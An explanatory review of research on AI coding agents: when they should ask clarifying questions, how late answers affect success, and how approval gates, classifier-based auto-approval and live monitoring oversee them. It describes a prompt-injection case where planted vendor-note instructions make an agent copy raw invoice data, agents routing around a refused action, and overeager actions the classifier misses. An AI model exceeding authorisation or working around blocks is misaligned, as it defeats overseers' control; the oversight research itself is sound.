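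Tang and colleagues measured how people's replies differ from a simulated user's, which few studies do. They had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent, and repeated the tasks with an ordinary simulated user. People wrote shorter replies, but the largest difference came after the agent had proposed a wrong plan. In 43% of these replies, people rejected the plan or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would fix it, compared with 7% for the simulated user.

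With people, 33% of first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 48% with the simulated user. After revisions, the figures were 8% and 6%. The simulated user therefore made the agent's first plans look worse and its revised plans look slightly better. The human participants had an easier job than a real dispatcher, because the software gave them the hidden facts in writing, checked each plan for them and offered hints about which fact a question concerned. A real dispatcher has to remember facts, such as a driver needing to be back early, and realise that they matter.

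People also differ. Chen and colleagues drew three types of user from records of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and had language models play them. Conversations with the expert user were short and productive, while those with the vague user were long and produced little. The third type changed their mind and kept adding requirements in later rounds. The tested models' performance varied substantially with the type of user, so a score from one cooperative oracle is weak evidence of how an agent will cope with a customer who doesn't yet know what they want.

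A larger gap is that neither benchmark tests wrong answers. HiL-Bench's stored answers are correct by definition, and Ambig-SWE's simulated user may only pass on what the original issue contains. Suppose the developer remembers an old policy and tells the agent that customers have 30 days to ask for a refund, but the shop has since changed the limit to 14. The agent asked because the answer was nowhere in the code, so it has nothing to check the reply against. It will write the 30-day limit into both the refund function and the tests, as with its guess about full refunds.

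## When an answer is worth most

HiL-Bench and similar tests measure whether an agent asks and whether its question is good, but not when in the run it asks. If the developer mentions partial refunds before step 3, the agent writes one function differently. If the developer mentions them after step 7, the agent has to rewrite the function and the tests and change the live database again.

### The value of information

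The *value of information* is the result a decision-maker can expect with an answer, minus the expected result without it. Howard's 1966 paper on the idea, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), works through the case of a company bidding for a contract. The company's own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its exact cost before bidding would add only 1/96 to that profit, but learning the rival's bid would add 27/96. The rival's bid has a range only twice as wide as the cost's, but learning it is worth 27 times as much because the company can act on it, by bidding slightly lower than the rival or staying out.

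Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a rule for agents. Let *b* be the agent's beliefs about what the user wants, and V(*b*) the expected result of the best action under those beliefs. For a question *q* with possible answers *y*,

VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) × V(*b* after hearing *y*) − V(*b*).

The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of each candidate question. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise continues the task.

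Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the shop gives partial refunds. A correct feature is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 0, and interrupting the developer subtracts 1. If the agent builds partial refunds without asking, it can expect 6. If it asks first, it gets 10 before subtracting the interruption, so the answer is worth 4 and the agent should ask. Now suppose the developer would spot a wrong version immediately and fix it in a minute, so that even the wrong version is worth 9. Building without asking then yields 9.6 on average, so the answer is worth only 0.4 and the agent should not ask. The agent is equally uncertain in both cases, so a fixed confidence threshold would make the wrong choice in one of them.

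Dong and colleagues compared their rule with such thresholds on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without any tuning, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the model still has to estimate the probabilities, so the rule has the same problem with overconfidence as Matsnev's method. Tang and colleagues' regret doesn't need probabilities, because it is based on the worst case, while the value of information is an average.

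*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the possibility that a user will correct the agent after it acts. When simulated users could make corrections with little effort, the method often estimated no benefit from asking first. On household planning tasks without such corrections, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when allowed to reason for longer, whether or not a question would have helped.

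These calculations treat the task as a single decision that the agent makes after asking some questions. On a long task, the agent may have taken dozens of actions by the time the answer comes.

### A limit on late answers

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose a simple bound on what a late answer can be worth:

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(*t*)).

VOI(0) is the value of having the answer from the beginning. C(*t*), the *commitment*, is the share of actions up to time *t* that depend on the missing fact.

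In the refund run, steps 1 and 2 only find and read the payment code, so C is zero after step 2. Steps 3 and 4 (the function and its tests) both depend on the refund policy, which brings C to 2/4. After step 7, five of the seven actions depend on it, so C is 5/7. If knowing the policy from the start would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points, the bound limits the gain from an answer to 20 points after step 4 and about 11 after step 7.

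Gulati and colleagues justify the bound by saying that an agent can't undo committed actions. That is true of some actions, such as sending an email, but an agent can easily rewrite a function. The formula also gives an odd result at the start of a run. If the first action depends on the missing fact, C is already 1 and the formula gives the answer no value, though the agent has lost only one action. It's better to treat the bound as a description of how delay does harm than as a law.

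The bound suggests that commitment to a wrong goal should build up early, because a goal shapes nearly everything the agent does. Answers about a missing data source should keep their value longer, because the gap affects only the steps that use the data and the agent may find the source on its own. The researchers base these predictions on how typical tasks unfold. They don't measure C, so their experiment tests the predictions but not the bound.

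### Answers at five points in a run

The experiment, which the team at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers published in May 2026, used 84 task variants, each with instructions that left something out: the *goal* (what to deliver), the *input* (which data to use), a *constraint* (a rule or limit) or the *context*. The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, where agents use various online tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which also supplied HiL-Bench's software tasks.

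Three models ran on all three benchmarks, and a fourth, DeepSeek V3.2, ran only on MCP-Atlas. Each model attempted each of its variants three times under each of seven conditions. In one condition it had full instructions, and in another it never received the missing information. In the other five, a message supplied that information 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through the run, measured against the length of the model's own runs with full instructions. The message was worded as an afterthought from the user, something like "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agent couldn't ask questions, so the results don't depend on its skill at noticing gaps. There were more than 6,000 runs.

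The clearest results are those for goal and input on MCP-Atlas. To compare them, take the improvement over the runs with no answer and divide it by the improvement from full information:

share of gain kept = (pass@3 with late answer − pass@3 with no answer) / (pass@3 with full information − pass@3 with no answer)

| Answer arrives | Goal: pass@3 | Goal: gain kept | Input: pass@3 | Input: gain kept |
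|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 100% | 0.57 | 100% |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 95% | 0.46 | 54% |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 25% | 0.36 | 12.5% |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 10% | 0.36 | 12.5% |
| At 70% | 0.39 | −2.5% | 0.32 | −4% |
| At 90% | 0.39 | −2.5% | 0.25 | −33% |
| Never | 0.40 | 0% | 0.33 | 0% |

The goal column fits the prediction well. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suited to a spreadsheet, and three of the models chose JSON, a format for programs, unless told otherwise. A message at 10% that asked for CSV fixed this without wasting any actions. At 50%, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions, and at 90% all of them had finished in the wrong format.

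The input column is less convincing. Gulati and colleagues write that answers up to the halfway point recover most of the possible gain, but in their figures only the answer at 10% recovers at least half of it. At 30%, an input answer has kept a smaller share of its value than a goal answer has. The input curve looks flatter mainly because there was less to gain.

The delays were also shorter than the percentages suggest. MCP-Atlas runs take only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means the first action, or the second in the longest runs, and "30%" means between the first and the sixth. Goal answers therefore lost most of their value within about four actions. This is a strong result for short tasks, but it gives little indication of whether the safe period in a 200-action run is four actions or twenty. The goal figures also come from only 18 pairings of a task with a model, so the drop from 0.78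 to 0.50 is a difference of five pairings.

### Are late answers worse than none?

Gulati and colleagues' full results don't support the claim in their abstract that deferring any type of clarification past the middle of a run leaves the agent worse off than never asking. Across the three benchmarks and the kinds of information each one covers, they report 22 results for answers given 70% or 90% of the way through a run. Twelve are above the result with no answer, four equal it and six are below it.

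On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight results for late answers are above the score with no answer. A constraint supplied 90% of the way through the run gave a pass@3 of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for no answer and 0.81 for full information, so about half the gain survived. Goal answers supplied at 70% scored 0.81, compared with 0.46 for no answer and 0.83 for full information, which preserved 95% of the gain. On MCP-Atlas, the same kind of answer did not help at that point. The difference is likely because SWE-Bench Pro's tests check only the final code, so an agent that has edited the wrong function can still go back and edit the right one.

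These results are also noisy, since each is based on only 12 to 31 pairings. Some late answers even beat full information, probably by chance and partly because a short message is harder to overlook than a detail in a long prompt. A few tasks took a single action with full instructions, so all five "delays" fell at the same moment. Even so, all eight results are hard to reconcile with the abstract.

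Six results fall below the baseline, three of them by 0.01. The largest gap, 0.20, is in a group of five pairings, so it equals a single pairing. The most suggestive result is for the input answer at 90% on MCP-Atlas, which is 0.25 against a baseline of 0.33, a difference of about two pairings out of 28.

A correct answer probably does harm sometimes if it arrives late. An ideal decision-maker could always ignore the answer, so its value would never fall below zero, but real agents try to use what they hear. In one office task, the agents learned halfway through that a budget report should give all figures in thousands, and some of them introduced rounding errors while converting the tables they had already finished. This experiment doesn't show that late answers usually do harm.

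TheAgentCompany adds little on this point because its tasks were too hard for the models. Even with full information, the models solved only 20% of the goal tasks and 29% of the input tasks, and they solved none of the constraint tasks under any condition. On MCP-Atlas, the constraint tasks had the same pass@3 of 0.12 with full information and with none, so no answer could have helped at any point.

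The effect of a late answer on wasted work is more consistent than its effect on success. Gulati and colleagues counted the actions agents took before receiving the answer that were absent from runs with full information. On TheAgentCompany, these rose from 0% of actions before the answer when it came 10% of the way through to 22% when it came 90% of the way through. On SWE-Bench Pro, they rose from 0.7 actions to 10.4. Some of that exploration was probably useful, so these figures are upper limits on wasted work. They still suggest that a late answer can add time and expense even when the agent finishes the task correctly.

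The percentage of a run completed is a crude measure of timing, since the same 30% can fall before or after the step where the missing fact matters. *AGIBenchmark* (November 2026) improves on this by giving the agent outdated information and, in most of its 24 task families, sending the correction when the agent first uses that information. The agent has usually not acted on the outdated information yet, so the test measures whether it takes up the correction and redoes its reasoning, but not whether it can repair completed work.

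### When models ask without a scripted answer

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask. Each model ran 100 sessions on tasks from TheAgentCompany that lacked some necessary facts, and could use a tool to ask a simulated user who had them. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, with the first question halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, even though every model's prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to use the tool to get it.

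All three models date from late 2025. The best newer models do better on HiL-Bench, and newer models may do better here too, but nobody seems to have repeated the timing study with them.

The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", an odd label because every task had something missing and the model asked nothing in almost half of its sessions. GPT-5.2's average of 43% is also inside their window for input, which contradicts their conclusion that no model asks within the best window for any kind of information. The case for asking about goals within the first 10% rests on MCP-Atlas. The sessions took place on TheAgentCompany, where answers about goals made no clear difference at any point. GPT-5.2 asked more often and slightly earlier than Claude but succeeded in 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show much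 about the effect of asking.

In these sessions, almost three quarters of all first questions came between 25% and 50% of the way through. By then an agent has usually started to build something.

### Asking after repeated failures

An agent can also wait until it gets stuck to ask for help. Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, tested this in the game Minecraft. Their system, AHCE, divides a job such as making a stone pickaxe into subtasks. A subtask fails when it exceeds a step limit, and the agent then tries to correct itself. The agent calls a human expert after more than a set number of consecutive failures. In the main experiment this number was 3, so the call came at the fourth failure.

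The experts were ten people who had played the game before, and each helped with all 15 tasks. On the hard tasks, the agent succeeded 10% of the time alone and 68% of the time when the experts read its log and gave free-form advice. Success rose to 82% when a separate model, trained to question people and turn their replies into a plan, handled the conversation. This model also cut the experts' time per hard task from 310 seconds to 79. On easy tasks, the agent always succeeded alone and never called an expert.

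Wang and colleagues then varied the threshold on two tasks. For the stone pickaxe, raising it from 1 to 3 cut human participation, measured as the expert's share of the total running time, from nearly 30% to 10%. Success changed little up to a threshold of 3 but fell sharply above it. For the simpler wooden sword, success stayed at 100% up to a threshold of 5. Part of the fall in participation comes from the measure itself, because an agent that keeps failing alone lengthens the run and so reduces the expert's share. The expert's time in seconds also fell, but on the pickaxe it levelled off at 50 to 60 seconds. The agent didn't know that it needed a wooden pickaxe to mine stone or that it should dig downwards to find any, so the expert eventually had to explain this.

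Why 3 and not 1 or 10? One more attempt makes sense as long as

cost of the attempt < chance that it succeeds × cost of asking.

If a question takes five minutes of someone's time and an attempt uses the equivalent of one minute, the agent should try again while its chance of success is above 20%. Each failure lowers that chance, and at some point the agent should ask. The right threshold therefore depends on the task, as the sword and the pickaxe show. It can also depend on what else the agent has to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that an agent with other work can gain by asking earlier, because it doesn't have to sit idle until the reply comes.

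Counting failures is still a crude method, because some failures give the agent much more information than others. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, put faults into the computer environments of 102 software repair tasks and marked the step at which each agent had seen enough to know it needed outside help. If a folder is read-only, for example, a refused edit is not enough evidence until the agent has also checked who owns the folder. Agents reached this point in 98.6% of the runs that needed help, after an average of 7.5 steps out of a maximum of 80, but a third of those runs continued until the steps ran out.

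Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, and telling them that this was an acceptable way to finish, reduced that share from 34.0% to 6.7%. The tool worked well for some models, but Qwen3-Coder-30B hardly ever used it. Asking for help at the first error would also have been wrong, because two of the twelve faults disappeared when the agent tried again.

### What the timing results imply for a rule

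AHCE's agent knew what it had to make but not how to make it, so its lack of knowledge led to failures. An agent with the wrong goal can finish without failing at anything. In the refund run, only one test failed, over a missing database column, so a failure counter set at 3 would never have called the developer. A good rule therefore needs two triggers. An agent should ask how to do something after a few failed attempts, or sooner if the failures show that it can't succeed alone. It should ask what the user wants before the first step that depends on the answer, even if everything is going well.

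That step is often not the first one. Reading the shop's code doesn't depend on the refund policy, so the agent loses little by reading it first, and HiL-Bench found that agents notice far more gaps once they have explored. But the time for reading is limited. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), 35 of 47 failed coding runs had taken their decisive wrong turn by the time of the first edit, usually while the agent was reading files and forming a mistaken idea of the problem. The point of no return came a median of six steps later. For the refund feature, the best moment to ask is between steps 2 and 3, when the agent has seen that nothing in the code covers refunds for part of an order and hasn't yet written anything.

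If the agent misses that moment, it should still ask. The SWE-Bench Pro results suggest that late answers keep much of their value when the work is easy to redo. The whole refund feature is easy to redo only until the migration on the live database at step 7, so the agent should ask the developer any open question about the policy before then, however many tests have passed.

No one has yet tested the two triggers together. The trigger for goals also requires the agent to know that something is missing, which can be hard when records look complete but are outdated, as in Ask2Decide.

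## Approving actions before they run

With an approval gate, the harness holds certain actions for a person's approval, such as the migration on the shop's live database at step 7. It does this whether or not the agent detects that it lacks information.

### What triggers a gate, and what a refusal does

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because its permission rules are documented in detail. In its Manual mode, the harness requires approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, but not for reading the project's files. In the refund run, the developer would get seven prompts: to write the function, write the tests, run them, write the migration, run it on the test copy, run the tests again, and run the migration on the live database, which is the only action that carries a serious risk.

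The run pauses at each prompt, and the person can usually allow the action once, allow that kind of action from now on, or refuse. If they refuse, the harness doesn't execute the tool call, and the agent is told of the refusal and chooses another action. The refusal covers only that call, so an agent that isn't allowed to run a database migration might write a small program that adds the same column. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tools let people distinguish between rejecting an action and ruling out the whole approach.

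The person approving an action often sees very little information about it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The refund developer might see the same migration command at steps 5 and 7, with only the database name changed.

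Even when an approval prompt shows the full command, the reviewer may not be able to tell that the action is forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can recognize the violation only by knowing what went into the file several steps earlier.

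### Fewer prompts through rules and sandboxes

An *allowlist* is a list of actions that need no approval. If the developer adds the test command to it, two of the seven prompts disappear. A setting that accepts all file edits in the project folder removes three more, and the developer can review those edits later. A *sandbox* is an isolated area in which commands can reach only certain files and network addresses. If the test database is inside the sandbox, the harness can let the agent run the migration there without approval, which leaves only the prompt for the live database.

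This works only if the rules are narrow and the sandbox is closed. A rule that allows any Python program also allows one that deletes the database. People often create broad rules by accident. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. The study tested a system called ConLeash, which limits each "Always Allow" permission to a specific boundary, such as one folder, while the ordinary version allowed every use of the tool. Sandboxes take more work because each new tool has to be configured and many tasks need network access.

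### Approval fatigue and the 93% figure

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to pay less attention to approval prompts after answering many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts.

A 93% acceptance rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so even a very careful reviewer would approve most requests. If 7 of every 100 requests deserve a refusal, users who refuse exactly those seven accept 93%, but so do users who refuse seven harmless requests and accept all the dangerous ones.

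Studies of approval give better evidence when they separate safe requests from unsafe ones. Hossain and colleagues did this with 80 volunteers, who each used one of four interfaces to decide whether to approve six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
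| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With the shortest prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Fatigue can't explain much of that, since each person made only 12 decisions in a session of about 20 minutes. With more information, people approved far fewer unsafe requests, but they took longer and refused slightly more safe ones. The advantage of the last interface over the full log could be due to chance, since the adjusted difference is 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

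The overall approval rate with the shortest prompt was 73%. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports about the same rate among 34 people who had to decide whether to approve each action in an agent's simulated day, but they approved only 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. The tasks in the two studies were too different to show which group was more careful, but the same overall rate can hide very different decisions. Some approvals of actions beyond the task may have been deliberate. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

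Fatigue itself develops over time, so the evidence has to follow the same people through many decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests several signs to look for:

- Review times fall while the acceptance rate stays the same, or don't rise when the requests become more complex.
- The reviewer disagrees with the agent less and less often, although its work hasn't improved.
- The reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.
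- The reviewer misses errors that the employer has planted on purpose, a method that airports use to test baggage screeners.

Planted errors give the most direct evidence, because the employer knows the right answer. These checks also amount to workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge people's productivity. Anthropic doesn't report results from any such checks alongside the 93%.

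People's own accounts suggest that permission requests cause fatigue. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so some of the skimming is a sensible way to save attention for the requests that matter.

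*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and files. User review contributed to the harm in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often automatic approval causes trouble.

### Does supervising make people worse at it?

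*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is a deeper problem than tired reviewers. A good supervisor needs to know the work, keep track of what the agent is doing and think critically about its proposals, but gets less practice at all three when the agent does most of the work.

"Ironies of automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation takes over the routine work and leaves the rare, difficult cases to an operator who has had little recent practice and may not know how the situation developed. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the resulting "out-of-the-loop" problem. People who passively monitor a system lose *situation awareness* (their grasp of what is happening and what it implies) and find it harder to take over when the automation fails.

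People can accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong (*automation bias*), and they agree with a recommendation more readily if they see it before forming their own view (*anchoring*). An approval prompt encourages both because it presents a finished proposal for approval. The paper also discusses the loss of skill over a longer period, citing Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 observational study of endoscopists who had worked with AI.

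The paper describes a possible feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its models on them, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next model produces more of both, and its users review even less critically.

Each link in this argument is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. Nobody has spent a year following people who approve agents' actions to measure whether they become worse at it. The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This distinction is fair but doesn't rule out adaptation. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*,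 Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) found that some of the 17 experienced developers they interviewed set limits in advance and planned with the agent, as well as monitoring runs and reviewing results. Some of the remedies in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* are similar, such as reviewing related actions in one batch. Others protect skill and attention by having people occasionally do the task unaided or rotate between jobs.

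### Automatic approvers

If a person can't give every request proper attention, software can decide the routine ones. Claude Code's *auto mode* leaves most approvals to a second language model. Willison (2026) described it in *Auto mode for Claude Code* on 24 March 2026, the day it launched. Interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default, so a user has to choose Manual mode to get its seven prompts.

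Each action goes through up to three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. File edits inside the project also run at once, because the developer can review and undo them with version control, the software that records every change to the code.
3. Everything else goes to the *classifier*, a model that decides whether to block the action. This includes most commands, requests to websites and changes outside the project.

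When the harness enters auto mode, it suspends broad rules such as "allow any Python program", because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the third tier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Allowed actions run, while blocked ones go to a second stage, which reviews the same material, reasons step by step, and makes the final decision. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or tool results, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

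Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real *overeager* actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorised:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In 1,000 harmless actions, the first stage alone would cause about 85 needless stops, and the two stages together about 4. Among ten overeager actions, the first stage alone would miss about 0.7 on average, and the two stages together about 1.7. In this example, adding the second stage avoids about 81 needless stops but lets through about one more overeager action. That is worthwhile if the extra action only creates an unwanted file, but not if it deletes the shop's orders.

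The 17% miss rate is very uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. That range also assumes the cases are typical, but they come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the classifier, which could make the result look better than it would on new ones. On the other hand, the test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, and the default is now Sonnet 5, which may do better.

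In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Judging what a person's words authorise is the hard part, and people find it hard too.

### When the person is called back

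When auto mode blocks an action, the harness returns the refusal to the agent and tells it to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the person to approve actions. If nobody was present, the harness originally ended the session at that point. According to the current documentation, the agent now continues without the blocked action.

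If needless blocks were independent, they would rarely reach these limits on their own. At a rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 reviewed actions to reach 20 blocks. With the first stage alone, it would take about 235, so a long session could easily return to manual prompts. But real blocks probably come in clusters, because a classifier that doesn't recognise the company's own servers will block one harmless action after another.

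For the refund feature, auto mode would probably have stopped the worst mistake, because the classifier blocks migrations on live systems by default. To allow one, the developer would have to name the specific database; "You can run migrations" would not be enough. Auto mode would not have caught the wrong assumption about full refunds, because edits to the project's files never reach the classifier. It also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so a developer who uses it has more reason to state the refund policy at the start.

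People who are called only for exceptions may still judge them badly. In a second group in Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the 18 actions first and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. This reduced the average time spent on decisions from 142 seconds to 120, but the group blocked 53.9% of the seven, compared with 59.6% in the group that decided on every action. A third group wrote its own standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%, mostly because people chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved the actions when asked. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show whether fewer prompts keep people alert over weeks of work.

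### Cursor's figures

Cursor, a competing coding tool, has a similar system that is now the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak write that allowlists and sandboxes handle most actions and a small model reviews the rest. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this model can open files, so it can check what a script does before allowing it. Opening files presumably also exposes it to any misleading text in them.

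The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Previously, some of Cursor's business customers had roughly 40% of actions blocked. Comparing these figures overstates the improvement, because the new ones are averages for all users and the old one comes from a few companies with unusually strict controls.

Cursor's 4% block rate and Anthropic's 0.4% can't be compared directly as measures of strictness, because Cursor's figure includes justified blocks, while Anthropic's counts only harmless actions. Cursor tested its classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from its own developers and on invented dangerous cases. Gomes and McPeak report figures showing that the system rarely bothers people, but give no rate for the dangerous actions it missed.

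### Should the law require approval for every action?

Anthropic argues against rules that require approval for every action. In a passage quoted by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, its researchers write that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". They would instead ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. Experienced users already tend to let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, so these rules would force them to go back to approving each action.

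Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, because an agent that rarely stops is more useful to its customers. There is also a reasonable case for mandatory human control. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people stopped 45% of unsafe requests even with the least informative prompt, and about three quarters with the best one. A company under pressure to work faster may remove a safeguard that mainly benefits other people, such as the shop's customers. Anthropic itself warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems.

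The evidence better supports requiring approval for a few serious or irreversible actions than for every action. In the refund run, six of the seven prompts would only have made the developer used to approving.

The European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach than either kind of approval rule. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk and the system's autonomy. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The Act doesn't generally require them to approve each action. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions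 for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, education and credit assessment. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by their own safety laws, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Before the amendment passed, Soares (2026) warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that some sensitive systems could escape the rules permanently, because the Act doesn't apply retroactively and the delay gives companies longer to introduce systems before the deadline.

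An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that writes a shop's refund feature would probably not. The screening agent's provider would then have to show that the person overseeing it can understand what it is doing. Even if people often click "approve", an approval prompt that shows one line of raw code would be a poor way to meet that duty.

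## Watching a run and interrupting it

A developer who doesn't want to answer seven approval prompts can let the refund run proceed and watch it instead. The agent acts without waiting for permission, and its actions appear on the screen one after another. If something looks wrong, the developer can stop the run, redirect it with a message such as "we give partial refunds too", or take over and write the function themselves.

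This works only if the person notices the problem in time. The agent writes the migration at step 5 and runs it on the live database at step 7, so a developer who reads the script immediately has two steps in which to object, perhaps less than a minute. By step 8, the developer can only repair the database. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about agents for the controls this kind of supervision needs. Of these, 37 clearly described how the system records an agent's actions, though a log on its own mostly helps people find out what has already happened. Only six made clear where somebody could step in before an action took effect, and only two made clear how to recover from a wrong one. The sample isn't representative, and companies may have controls they don't publish.

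### What the agent has to do with a message

A language model reads new text only when the harness calls it again, so a message sent during a long command waits until the command finishes, unless the harness stops the command early. The agent then has to work out what the message changes, find the finished work that depended on the old request, and correct it without discarding the rest. If the developer writes "the limit is 14 days, not 30" after step 4, the agent has to change the function and the tests, but it can keep what it learned about the payment code.

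Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built InterruptBench to measure how well agents adapt when a user changes a request during a run. It uses 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a forum. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task in three ways. In an *addition*, the first request leaves something out; in a *revision*, it contains a mistake; and in a *retraction*, it includes a condition that the user later drops. A message during the run then restores the original task. The software records a run with the altered request, replays the first 60% of it, inserts the message and lets the agent continue.

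The table gives the share of tasks that ended correctly without the message and with it, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
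| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Every model made some use of the messages, but even the best finished only about half of the tasks. The experiment has no condition in which the agent gets the complete request from the start, so it's hard to tell how much of the failure comes from the interruption. Some of the tasks may have been too difficult anyway. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

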